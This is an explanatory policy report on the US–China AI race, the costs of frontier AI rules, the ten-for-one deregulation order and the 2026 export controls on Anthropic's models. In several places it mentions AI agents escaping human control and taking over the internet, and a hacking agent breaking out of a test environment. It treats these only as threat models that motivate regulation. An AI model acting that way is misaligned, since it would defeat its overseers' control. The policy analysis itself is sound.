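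Someone who says that "every month counts", as Sacks does in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, should therefore say which kind of month a rule would take away. A review might do more harm than the table shows if it dragged on, or if developers depended on early sales to pay for the next model. Foreign customers might also switch to Chinese models, most of which anyone can download. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* connects this risk with Washington's new limits on releases.

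The rules that American states have passed slow AI development by much less than 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates how much laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act add to the cost of training a model. It starts with the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, and allows $25 million for a company to do similar work. Training costs at least $25 billion, so this adds no more than 0.1%. People at AI companies told the blog that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1%, and the post allows another 1% for future requirements such as outside audits.

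The same post estimates that America's tenfold advantage in computing power gives it a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, a 2% rise in costs would shorten that lead by three to six days. The estimate is informal, and the 1% is a guess by insiders, but even if it were five times too low, the lead would shrink by only about a month.

The post makes an exception for rules on companies that use AI. A law like Colorado's original AI Act could deter thousands of small firms and non-profits from using AI at all. China is counting on adoption in factories, robots and drones to make up for its weaker models. The consultancy American Global Strategies, which argues for low regulation in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, similarly expects the contest to depend on who innovates and spreads AI fastest. On this view, the race argument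 is stronger against broad rules for users than against narrow rules for frontier developers.

### If China learns from American models

The table assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China*, first published by The Conversation in September 2026, denies this. It compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, an analogy it credits to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. If the boat slows, the skier does too, so American rules could also slow China.

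The rope in this analogy is mainly the distillation of American models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Chinese companies also benefit from published research, leaked ideas and training material that becomes cheaper a few months after American companies first buy it. ChinaTalk calls all this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

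How much this changes the calculation depends on how much Chinese development slows when American development does. If American development slows by 10% and China's by 5%, two years of the rule shrinks the lead by 1.2 months instead of 2.4. If China also slows by 10%, the lead stays at eight months. Delaying releases looks even less harmful to the lead. ChinaTalk reasons that if American companies held models back for six extra months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, so the gap between the best models might hardly change.

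The water-skier argument is flawed because its evidence mostly concerns how far behind China is, not how fast it moves. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China recover about half of that. This implies that China would be about 13 months behind without American help, but not that it would stop if America did, or even slow by half. Chinese companies have their own chips, data and researchers.

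The estimate suggests that America could slow by 10% for nearly 11 years before China overtook it, if nothing else changed. China could almost catch up by copying, but to overtake it would have to make up the full 13 months by its own efforts. Other things probably would change in that time, since Astral Codex Ten reports that China hopes to catch up in chip production within ten years.

American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers harvest by 90–99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. If the safeguards work, China should fall further behind, which would give America more room to regulate. But China's pace would then depend less on America's, so supporters of regulation can't claim the full benefit of a wider lead and also assume that an American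 slowdown would slow China as much as before.

*Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, rejects the analogy altogether and asks why American companies do not "lie down and sleep" if China would stop whenever they did. Global Times has an interest in China's reputation for innovation, but the question is fair. American progress has never slowed, so nobody has tested what China would do if it did.

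### China's own AI rules

China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). They began in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms, followed by restrictions on deepfakes. Later ones require labels on AI-generated content and address psychological harm to users. Supporters of the race argument sometimes wrongly describe China as having no rules. The commentator Scott Jennings, for example, said that China was speeding ahead "with zero regulation" (quoted in Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage*, 2026).

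China's 2023 regulation on generative AI has had the most effect. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer must register it with the government and test it with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subversion to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly", and the developer must screen its training data in a similar way. At first some companies waited several months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses of AI.

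China then narrowed the gap with the United States anyway. Sheehan does not think the rules caused this. He credits researchers, capital and engineering, along with a habit of writing narrow rules quickly and revising them often. Regulators who knew little about algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with companies, and enforcement became more reasonable.

China's progress shows that a country can test models before release and still compete. But it might have progressed faster without testing, and some companies gave up on generative AI because of the rules. The rules are also more like the 30-day review than the 10% slowdown, because they restrict what the public may use and largely leave internal research alone. Their main purpose is censorship, and teaching a chatbot to avoid forbidden political subjects doesn't show that a company can keep a hacking agent inside a test environment.

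Such rules might also hurt a leader more than a follower. Chinese companies could study better American models already on the market while they waited for approval, but an American company in the same position would have no better foreign model to study.

On premise four, China does make sacrifices to control AI, but mainly for its own political reasons. Its officials have also called for international oversight, including at the UN Security Council in September. These statements make an agreement more plausible but don't commit China to slowing down if America does.

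### Whether the race can be won

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. Abiri thinks the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules seriously hold back innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

Against the first assumption, Abiri cites a performance gap that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, but this is the same kind of percentage as Stanford's and has the same weakness. Epoch AI's figures suggest instead that no single model stays ahead for long, and that American companies keep replacing the leader with a better one. A lead that has to be renewed every few months is as much a reason to keep up the pace as to relax. Against the second assumption, Abiri argues that investment flows towards regulated markets,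 which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that GDPR made American investors warier of Europe. But frontier rules can be worthwhile without attracting investment, as long as they cost less than the harm they prevent.

The reply to the third assumption is stronger. Dangerous abilities spread, so a country that races ahead without safeguards may soon face the same abilities in its enemies' hands. The restricted release of Mythos Preview suggests how a short lead can help. It gave defenders some months to fix flaws before rivals had anything as good, and a general release on the first day would have wasted much of that time.

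Arbel and Tokson, who had earlier joined Lin in arguing for regulating AI as a technology, dispute the first premise. They argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race, and that the leader can help whoever is behind by going faster. OpenAI kept the methods behind its reasoning model o1 largely secret, but competitors learned from its release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later.

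A lead can matter even if the race has no finish line, though. An air force that has better aircraft for eight months has an advantage in a war fought during those months. Arbel and Tokson grant that an American lead is worth having. Their more persuasive, modest conclusion is that governments should weigh the lead against other costs and benefits, as they do for medicines and cars, instead of treating it as decisive on every question.

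Commercial motives also help explain why the argument is so common. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a researcher at the think tank New America says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The companies' interest in the argument is a reason to check its premises, but doesn't show that it is false.

### If AI automates AI research

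Supporters of speed have a good reply to the point about finishing lines, which is that the first country where AI takes over most AI research could keep widening its lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers say their models already speed up their research.

Suppose automation triples the pace of progress, and China achieves it eight months after America does. In those eight months, American companies make 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate. Each month that America's automation was delayed would shrink that advantage by three months' worth. The 30-day review, which had little effect in the table, would still have little effect if companies could use the model internally while they waited, but a rule that delayed the start of automation would reduce America's lead substantially.

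China would then speed up too and reach America's position eight months later. So the advantage lasts only if America does something irreversible with it, such as disabling China's weapons. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, because many of its systems are not networked. They also expect limits on chips and electricity to stop research progress from compounding.

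Supporters of rules start from the same premise. If research speeds up threefold, people have a third of the time to notice that a model has become dangerous, and they may be relying on other models to check it. Arbel and Tokson compare building superintelligence before anyone can align it to racing towards a brick wall. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure" against any company slowing alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

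The dispute therefore depends on premise five. Suppose going faster cuts the chance of losing to China from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 10%. Speed is then worth it only if losing to China would be more than half as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction will probably reject that trade, while someone who puts the added risk of losing control at a tenth of a percentage point, rather than five points, will probably accept it. Neither set of figures can come from benchmarks, and people who make the race argument usually leave them out.

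### The call to slow down and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. He feared that large numbers of AI agents outside human control might take over the internet, possibly within six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

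Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. These measures are meant to lengthen the American lead so that US companies can slow down and still stay ahead. A Chinese telecoms analyst in the same article said that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

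Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to progress more slowly than they would under competition, because customers then get less for their money. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

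Even without competition from China, a company that slows alone may lose customers to its American rivals, and companies that agree to slow together may break antitrust law. Legislation binding all of them would avoid both problems. The plaintiffs in the case do not object to a company slowing on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", but said he would form an AI task force and appoint a new AI czar.

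## Applying a ten-for-one repeal rule to frontier AI

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so for now any binding federal rule would have to come from an agency using powers it already has. Since January 2025, a presidential order has told agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. Very few federal rules deal with AI, so agencies might be unable to find ten to repeal, which could leave frontier AI effectively unregulated. Whether that happens depends on what the order counts as a regulation and as a repeal, and on how much of the law that binds AI developers comes from federal agencies.

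### What the order requires

Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, sets both the ten-for-one rule and a separate regulatory budget, which caps the total cost that an agency's new rules may add in a year, net of savings from repeals. In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, the total had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House, sets an allowance for each agency that may permit an increase in costs or require a cut. An agency cannot issue a rule that would put it over its allowance unless the law requires the rule or OMB's director approves it in writing.

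Most of the important definitions come from *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025). Clark was then acting head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews agencies' rules before publication.

A new rule needs ten offsets only if it is final, imposes costs and is "significant". A rule can be significant because it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, or because it raises novel legal or policy issues. Significant guidance documents and orders that work like rules also count, so an agency can't avoid the requirement by issuing a rule as a letter.

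The definition of a repeal is much broader and includes any final action that lowers costs, however small. An agency can revise a rule instead of abolishing it, withdraw old guidance or shorten a form. The action doesn't have to concern the same subject as the new rule, so a shortage of AI rules to repeal wouldn't stop an agency from issuing a new one. A cabinet department counts as one agency, so the Commerce Department, which manages ocean fisheries, could in principle offset an AI rule by loosening a fisheries rule. Routine annual catch limits don't count.

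The agency must justify each repeal on its merits. Clark's guidance forbids it from citing the need for an offset as even part of the reason.

The order and the guidance also provide several ways out.

| Ground | What the agency gains |
|---|---|
| National security, foreign affairs or immigration | Full exemption |
| Trivial cost (the guidance gives an example of $50,000 in total) | Possible exemption from some or all of the requirements |
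| Emergency | Usually only more time to find the offsets |
| Deadline set by Congress or a court | Permission to issue the rule on time and offset it afterwards |
| Request from the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy | Exemption, which OMB's director must grant |

The last of these means that the White House can exempt any rule it wants. An agency that misses its target at the end of the year must send OMB a plan for catching up within 30 days, but the guidance sets no other penalty. No one can sue to enforce the order. OIRA enforces it earlier, when it reviews a rule and can refuse to let it through.

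### A testing rule for frontier models

Suppose the Commerce Department wants to require developers of frontier models to test them for hacking ability before release and send it the results. Ten developers would each spend $5 million a year on this, or $50 million in total. This example assumes that Commerce has the legal power to impose the requirement, which is far from certain.

The cost is below $100 million, but OIRA would almost certainly treat the first federal testing rule for AI as novel and therefore significant.

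Commerce would probably ask for the national security exemption first. The guidance attaches two conditions. A cost-benefit analysis must show that the rule's main direct benefit is to national or homeland security, and a test for hacking ability might well meet that condition. For a binding rule, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip the usual public consultation. Agencies mostly use that exception when they cannot wait, so Commerce would struggle to justify it for a rule it had spent a year preparing, but might succeed with one it rushed out after an attack. This gives Commerce a strange incentive to wait. The second condition is not in the order itself, so OMB could remove it by changing the guidance.

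The exemption may be easier to get than the guidance suggests. In *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, counted the planned and recent rules that agencies had marked as exempt. Commerce had the most, with 93. The think tank could not see a clear connection between some of these and any exemption in the order, and it suspected that officials had labelled some by mistake.

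Without an exemption, Commerce has to estimate the rule's cost. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* treats rules as permanent by default and applies a 7% discount rate. A cost of $50 million a year, continuing forever, therefore has a present value of $50 million divided by 0.07, or $714 million. A fund of that size earning 7% would pay out $50 million every year forever. The office also discounts costs to 2024 for its database, so a rule with the same costs starting in 2027 would be recorded at $583 million.

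If the testing rule expired after seven years, as the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would, Commerce would need less than half the savings to offset it. The rule's present value before the adjustment to 2024 would be about $269 million, though developers would still pay the same each year while it lasted. This lower figure would apply only if OIRA accepted the expiry date as a good reason to depart from its assumption that the rule is permanent.

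A rule's benefits do not reduce the costs that must be offset. A rule requiring the $200 million-a-year containment system from the liability example would enter the regulatory budget as a $2.9 billion cost, with no credit for the harm it prevents. An older order still requires agencies to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, but a rule that passes this test easily needs the same offsets as an equally costly one that barely passes.

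### Finding the offsets, or borrowing them

Commerce now needs ten deregulatory actions and $714 million in savings. Agencies can bank surplus actions and savings as credits that do not expire, so credits from fiscal 2025 can still count. The figures below are from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, and the last column assumes that no one has added to or used these credits since.

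| Agency | Deregulatory actions | New significant rules | Net savings | Could it offset the testing rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 9 | 0 | None | No. It is one action and $714 million short |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 10 | 1 | $418 million | No. Its one new rule used up the ten actions, and it is $296 million short |
| Energy Department | 15 | 0 | $2.3 billion | Yes |
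| Department of Homeland Security | 32 | 0 | $47.7 billion | Yes |

The same rule would be hard for the Commerce Department to meet and easy for the Energy Department, where Hawley and Blumenthal want to put AI testing. Commerce has some of the most relevant expertise in the federal government because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek's model, but it had the fewest rules to repeal in exchange for new ones.

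The Commerce Department can probably find ten rules to repeal, since the American Action Forum counted 64 deregulatory entries from Commerce in the 2026 agenda. Saving enough money could be harder. The Transportation Department completed 78 deregulatory actions in fiscal 2025 and saved a total of $23 million, or about $300,000 each. At that rate, Commerce would need about 2,400 actions to offset the cost of one AI testing rule.

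Commerce could also use another department's credits. Credits move freely within a department, but to get them from another one, an agency must write to OMB's director, who consults the supplying department and decides whether the transfer is appropriate. The Treasury reported $128.6 billion in savings for fiscal 2025, and $714 million is about half of 1% of that. The savings exist, so Commerce would mainly need to persuade OMB to transfer them. OMB could approve the transfer if it wanted the rule, and it could probably stop a rule it opposed even without the credit requirement.

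### What the first year's figures contain

Federal agencies reported 646 deregulatory actions and five new significant rules in fiscal 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1, with savings of $211.8 billion. The White House (2025) said these savings exceeded the total for President Trump's entire first term.

*Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, is a sceptical reading of the accounts. It first objects to the 129-to-1 ratio, which counts every cost-reducing action on one side but only significant rules on the other. OIRA defends the difference as a way to encourage agencies to remove small burdens as well as large ones. That may be a sensible incentive, but it means the two counts are not comparable.

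Of the 646 actions, 428 changed guidance, policy letters and internal documents rather than the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the binding rules. The centre accepts that such documents can impose real burdens, but new administrations routinely reverse them. The other 218 actions changed the code, but most dealt with programmes that were already obsolete. The Agriculture Department, for example, took credit for cutting tobacco rules from programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier.

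The savings raise similar doubts. The Treasury supplied 61% of them without changing a single regulation in the code. It mainly listed tax notices, many of which declare old guidance obsolete, including some on tax provisions that Congress had repealed years before. It is hard to see what this saved if no taxpayer was still spending money to comply. The Department of Homeland Security counted the rescission of chemical security standards whose legal authority had expired in July 2023. The Department of Health and Human Services counted an update to Medicare payments that it has to issue every year. These three departments account for 92% of the reported savings, and OIRA has not published the worksheets that would let outsiders check them.

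The centre does find that agencies regulated less in 2025. The number of final rules with the largest economic effects fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Outgoing administrations hurry rules out, which inflates the 2024 figure, but 43 is also lower than the 70 in President Biden's first year and the 54 in President Obama's. The American Action Forum's *2025* (2026), a review of that year's rules, likewise concludes that the order largely held down new costs. Neither comparison shows how much the order itself contributed, because the people running the agencies might have written few rules without it.

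If an agency can earn credits by withdrawing guidance on defunct tax provisions, ten credits are easy to earn, and the quota is a weaker barrier to a new AI rule than its name suggests. At ten per rule, the 646 actions would cover 64 new significant rules, and agencies had issued five. A critic would therefore find it difficult to argue both that most of the repeals are bookkeeping and that the need for ten repeals makes a frontier AI rule impossible.

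### Fiscal 2026

The reported savings for the second year are much larger. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) projected $1.5 trillion. According to the American Action Forum, agencies had reached about $1.1 trillion by 2 July. Of that, $1.09 trillion came from the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, along with the vehicle emission limits that depended on it. Everything else came to about $18 billion. The repeal would offset roughly 1,500 frontier testing rules costing $714 million each, if OMB let other agencies use the savings.

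The ratio of repeals to new rules depends heavily on who is counting. *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, gives the administration's figure of 752 rollbacks between October 2025 and early July. The American Action Forum, which counts published rules with a measurable economic effect, found 70 deregulatory rules and 11 regulatory ones over almost the same period, or about six to one. Its later *Checking In on Operation Deregulation* (2026) reports 67 and 13 for calendar 2026, and adds that rules claiming an exemption had brought $7.1 billion in new costs.

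The strictest comparison comes from *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian group that supports the policy. Among recently completed rules with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, the institute counted 25 that removed burdens and 12 that added them, or about two to one. It thinks smaller actions and withdrawn guidance may eventually make up the difference, but says the administration has yet to demonstrate a ten-for-one ratio.

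A White House official told Bloomberg in July that a full accounting would have to wait until the fiscal year ended. A later White House summary claims more than 400 rules cut and $1.5 trillion saved. *290 Orders In 21 Months* (Bolden, 2026) reports the savings as about $17,500 a year for a family of four. That cannot be an annual figure, because it is a family's share of the whole $1.5 trillion. If the total is a present value, as in OIRA's accounts, the yearly equivalent at a 7% discount rate is $105 billion, or about $1,200 per family.

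The regulatory budget is also less developed than the order implies. In April 2026, halfway through the fiscal year, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs was still promising in its online *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* to release agencies' cost allowances for fiscal 2026 "in the future". An agency planning an AI rule at that point could not have looked up its limit.

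### Earlier quotas

President Trump's first attempt, a January 2017 order, set a quota of two repeals for each new rule. Agencies counted in the same lopsided way, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The American Action Forum notes that 2018 was the only calendar year of that term in which agencies reported a net reduction in costs, so costs can rise even under a quota.

Agencies issued 23 economically significant rules in the first year of the two-for-one order and 43 in the first year of the ten-for-one order. Many of the 43 may have removed burdens, since an agency usually has to issue a new rule to repeal an old one. Still, the comparison suggests that the required number of repeals has little to do with how many rules agencies issue.

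Britain and Canada designed their rules differently. From 2011, British ministers had to offset each pound of new cost to business with a pound of savings, and the government later raised this to two pounds and then three. Canada's 2012 rule, which parliament made law in 2015, applies to administrative burden, the work of filling in forms, keeping records and reporting. OIRA calls both countries' reforms "successful" when it defends its own way of counting, but it cites no evaluation of either, so its praise is weak evidence that quotas work.

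The testing rule would face different requirements under each design. Under Britain's three-for-one version, ministers would need to find savings of $150 million a year but would not have to repeal a particular number of rules. If only $5 million of the $50 million went on paperwork, a Canadian department would have to offset that $5 million and remove one regulation. The American order requires ten actions, but only about a dollar of savings for each dollar of cost, plus any further cut required by the agency's allowance. It can therefore require smaller savings than the British rule did.

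### Which AI rules the quota reaches

The ten-for-one order most affects rules that an agency chooses to write under its existing powers. The FCC could write such a rule for AI. ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* reports that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The ten-for-one order also covers agencies that, like the FCC, used to act independently of the White House. According to Bloomberg, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove the heads of these agencies at will, and the agencies must now coordinate their rules with OIRA.

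However, an FCC standard might not need offsets. If the state laws it replaced cost developers $15 million a year and the federal standard cost $10 million, total costs would fall, and the FCC could plausibly record the standard as a deregulatory action. The accounting therefore favours federal AI rules that replace state rules over those that add to them.

Even ordinary rules that add costs still get through despite the quota. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's list of completed rules includes a requirement for reminders to fasten rear seat belts. Somebody in the administration does have to want such a rule enough to let it through.

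**Rules that Congress orders.** The order defines a regulation as a statement by an agency, so it does not cover duties that Congress writes directly into a statute. Most of what the FRONTIER Act would require of developers, such as publishing a safety plan, could take this form. Where Congress leaves details to an agency, the guidance recognises a rule as required by statute only if Congress has set both an explicit requirement and an explicit timeframe. The agency can then meet the deadline first and find its offsets later. A law saying only that Commerce "may" set testing standards would not qualify for this delay.

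In 2022 Congress ordered a close parallel, a rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to report cyberattacks. In July 2026 the government still had the rule scheduled for September, and the American Action Forum lists it as able to claim an exemption. Its projected cost is $1.3 billion, more than the hypothetical testing rule would cost, so a large reporting duty can at least stay on the agenda under ten-for-one.

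**National security powers.** In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and it did not have to repeal anything first. Mint's *Tech CEOs, Trump administration ask G-20 to adopt pro-AI policies* reports that the administration has also begun to review the most powerful models before release, but calls the testing voluntary and has not made it mandatory. The quota may encourage voluntary testing, because an official can negotiate an agreement with a developer more quickly than they can propose a binding rule and find ten others to repeal. However, outsiders can't comment on a draft of the agreement, and the company can withdraw from it.

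A presidential order about federal agencies does not bind state legislatures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for Congress to copy the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states. Only the preemption would remove the state duties, and it would require an act of Congress. State attorneys general can also keep suing under general law, as California's has done over the Hugging Face break-in.

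An American developer that offers a model in the EU must comply with the AI Act, whatever rules the White House sets for its own agencies. But the repeal quota could stop the United States from adopting similar rules at home. The guidance warns that an agency may have to offset the cost of raising American requirements to match those of a foreign government or an international body, which would be a real obstacle for anyone who wants common standards across countries.

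### How little there was to repeal

The federal duty that came closest to regulating frontier models ended before President Trump signed the ten-for-one order. President Biden's 2023 AI order required developers of high-risk systems to share safety test results with the government before release. Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that this requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, eleven days before signing his own. Axios' *Trump rolls back Biden AI executive order* (2025) reports that it was one of nearly 80 orders he rescinded that day, and confirms that the duty to share test results ended with it.

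The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* argues that revoking the 2023 order had little substantive impact, because agencies had essentially finished the tasks it gave them. That is fair for one-off tasks such as writing guidance, but less so for the testing duty, because developers would have had to keep sharing results for each new model.

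The ten-for-one order cannot explain why federal agencies had so few AI rules in early 2025. Congress had not passed a frontier law, and President Biden had relied on an order that his successor could cancel with a signature. Cancelling the ten-for-one order would not produce a testing rule either, because the administration that signed it thinks AI needs little regulation and would presumably go on thinking so. Bolden points out that a future president could undo such orders just as quickly. A president who wanted frontier rules could revoke the quota or simply have the chief of staff ask for an exemption.

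The ten-for-one rule therefore makes a federal agency less likely to impose a costly new duty on frontier developers on its own initiative, though it does not leave them effectively unregulated. The effect is stronger if the agency has few savings to trade and the White House is indifferent, which was almost exactly Commerce's position in 2025. An agency with a strong safety case could lose months looking for offsets, or drop the idea before anyone outside heard of it, and OIRA's accounts would not include rules abandoned that early. A member of Congress who wants a testing duty can avoid most of this difficulty by writing the duty into the statute and setting a firm deadline for any rules the agency has to add.

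## Checking what replaced federal AI rules in the United States

The ten-for-one order covers all regulation. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump also removed the main federal duties written for AI, so the United States has since offered a rough test of what happens when a government removes such duties. For almost 17 months, frontier developers faced few binding federal duties. Then, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and the company switched off its two most advanced models for every customer.

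### The duties that ended in January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It mostly gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 imposed duties on companies. According to the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or planned to, had to tell the government about its training activities, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

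None of this let an official stop a release, so a developer could report an alarming test result and launch the model the next day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, identifies only two main categories of regulation in the order and describes both as small compared with what the Trump administration later built.

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report but not the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute examine their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, which later tested DeepSeek's model, and kept its main function, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and Google, Microsoft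 and xAI had agreed to take part, so the largest developers were still voluntarily supplying information the government could no longer require.

### The 2025 order and the AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. It also called for an action plan within 180 days.

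Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the resulting plan, published that July. Its three parts dealt with speeding up innovation, building data centres and other infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Trump signed three orders with it. One was meant to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government, another to speed up permits for data centres, and the third to promote exports of American AI.

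Alongside its deregulatory measures, Tom's Hardware notes, the plan put CAISI in charge of national security assessments of models and asked regulators to explore using such tests when they apply existing law to AI.

One AI-specific rule also remained in federal regulations after the government announced its repeal. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required an export licence for chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but it did so in a press release. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* found in July 2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce could start enforcing it again without writing a new rule.

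### What the June 2026 order provides

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, led officials to consider a mandatory review of new models. A May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump abandoned that draft, and Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, reduced the period to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

The order concerns "covered frontier models". Under the White House text, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Because this threshold is based on capability, it could cover a model like Cedar's. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the definition if it was bad at hacking.

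The order tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for covered models. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

Under the text, the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 July and to the public on 1 August, the government could have it from 1 June, two months before ordinary customers.

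Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. This is narrower than a promise not to require one, because section 5 preserves all existing agency powers. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to sue under the order. The legal website Just Security argued that the disclaimer conceded little, since the president could not lawfully have created a licence without a statute authorising it. The Commerce Department found such a statute within ten days.

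The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, points out weaknesses in the voluntary design. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report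 carried by News Times (2026). In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane writes that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

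Commerce has fairly often used private letters of this kind to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. But Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce had never used its power over emerging technologies in this way before.

The regulation was a poor legal basis for the letter. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the regulation concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the letter covered practically all foreigners. A nurse in Canada who used Fable 5 to summarise medical articles, for example, lost access. On 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce in writing what the factual basis was and whether it had followed the notice process that the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

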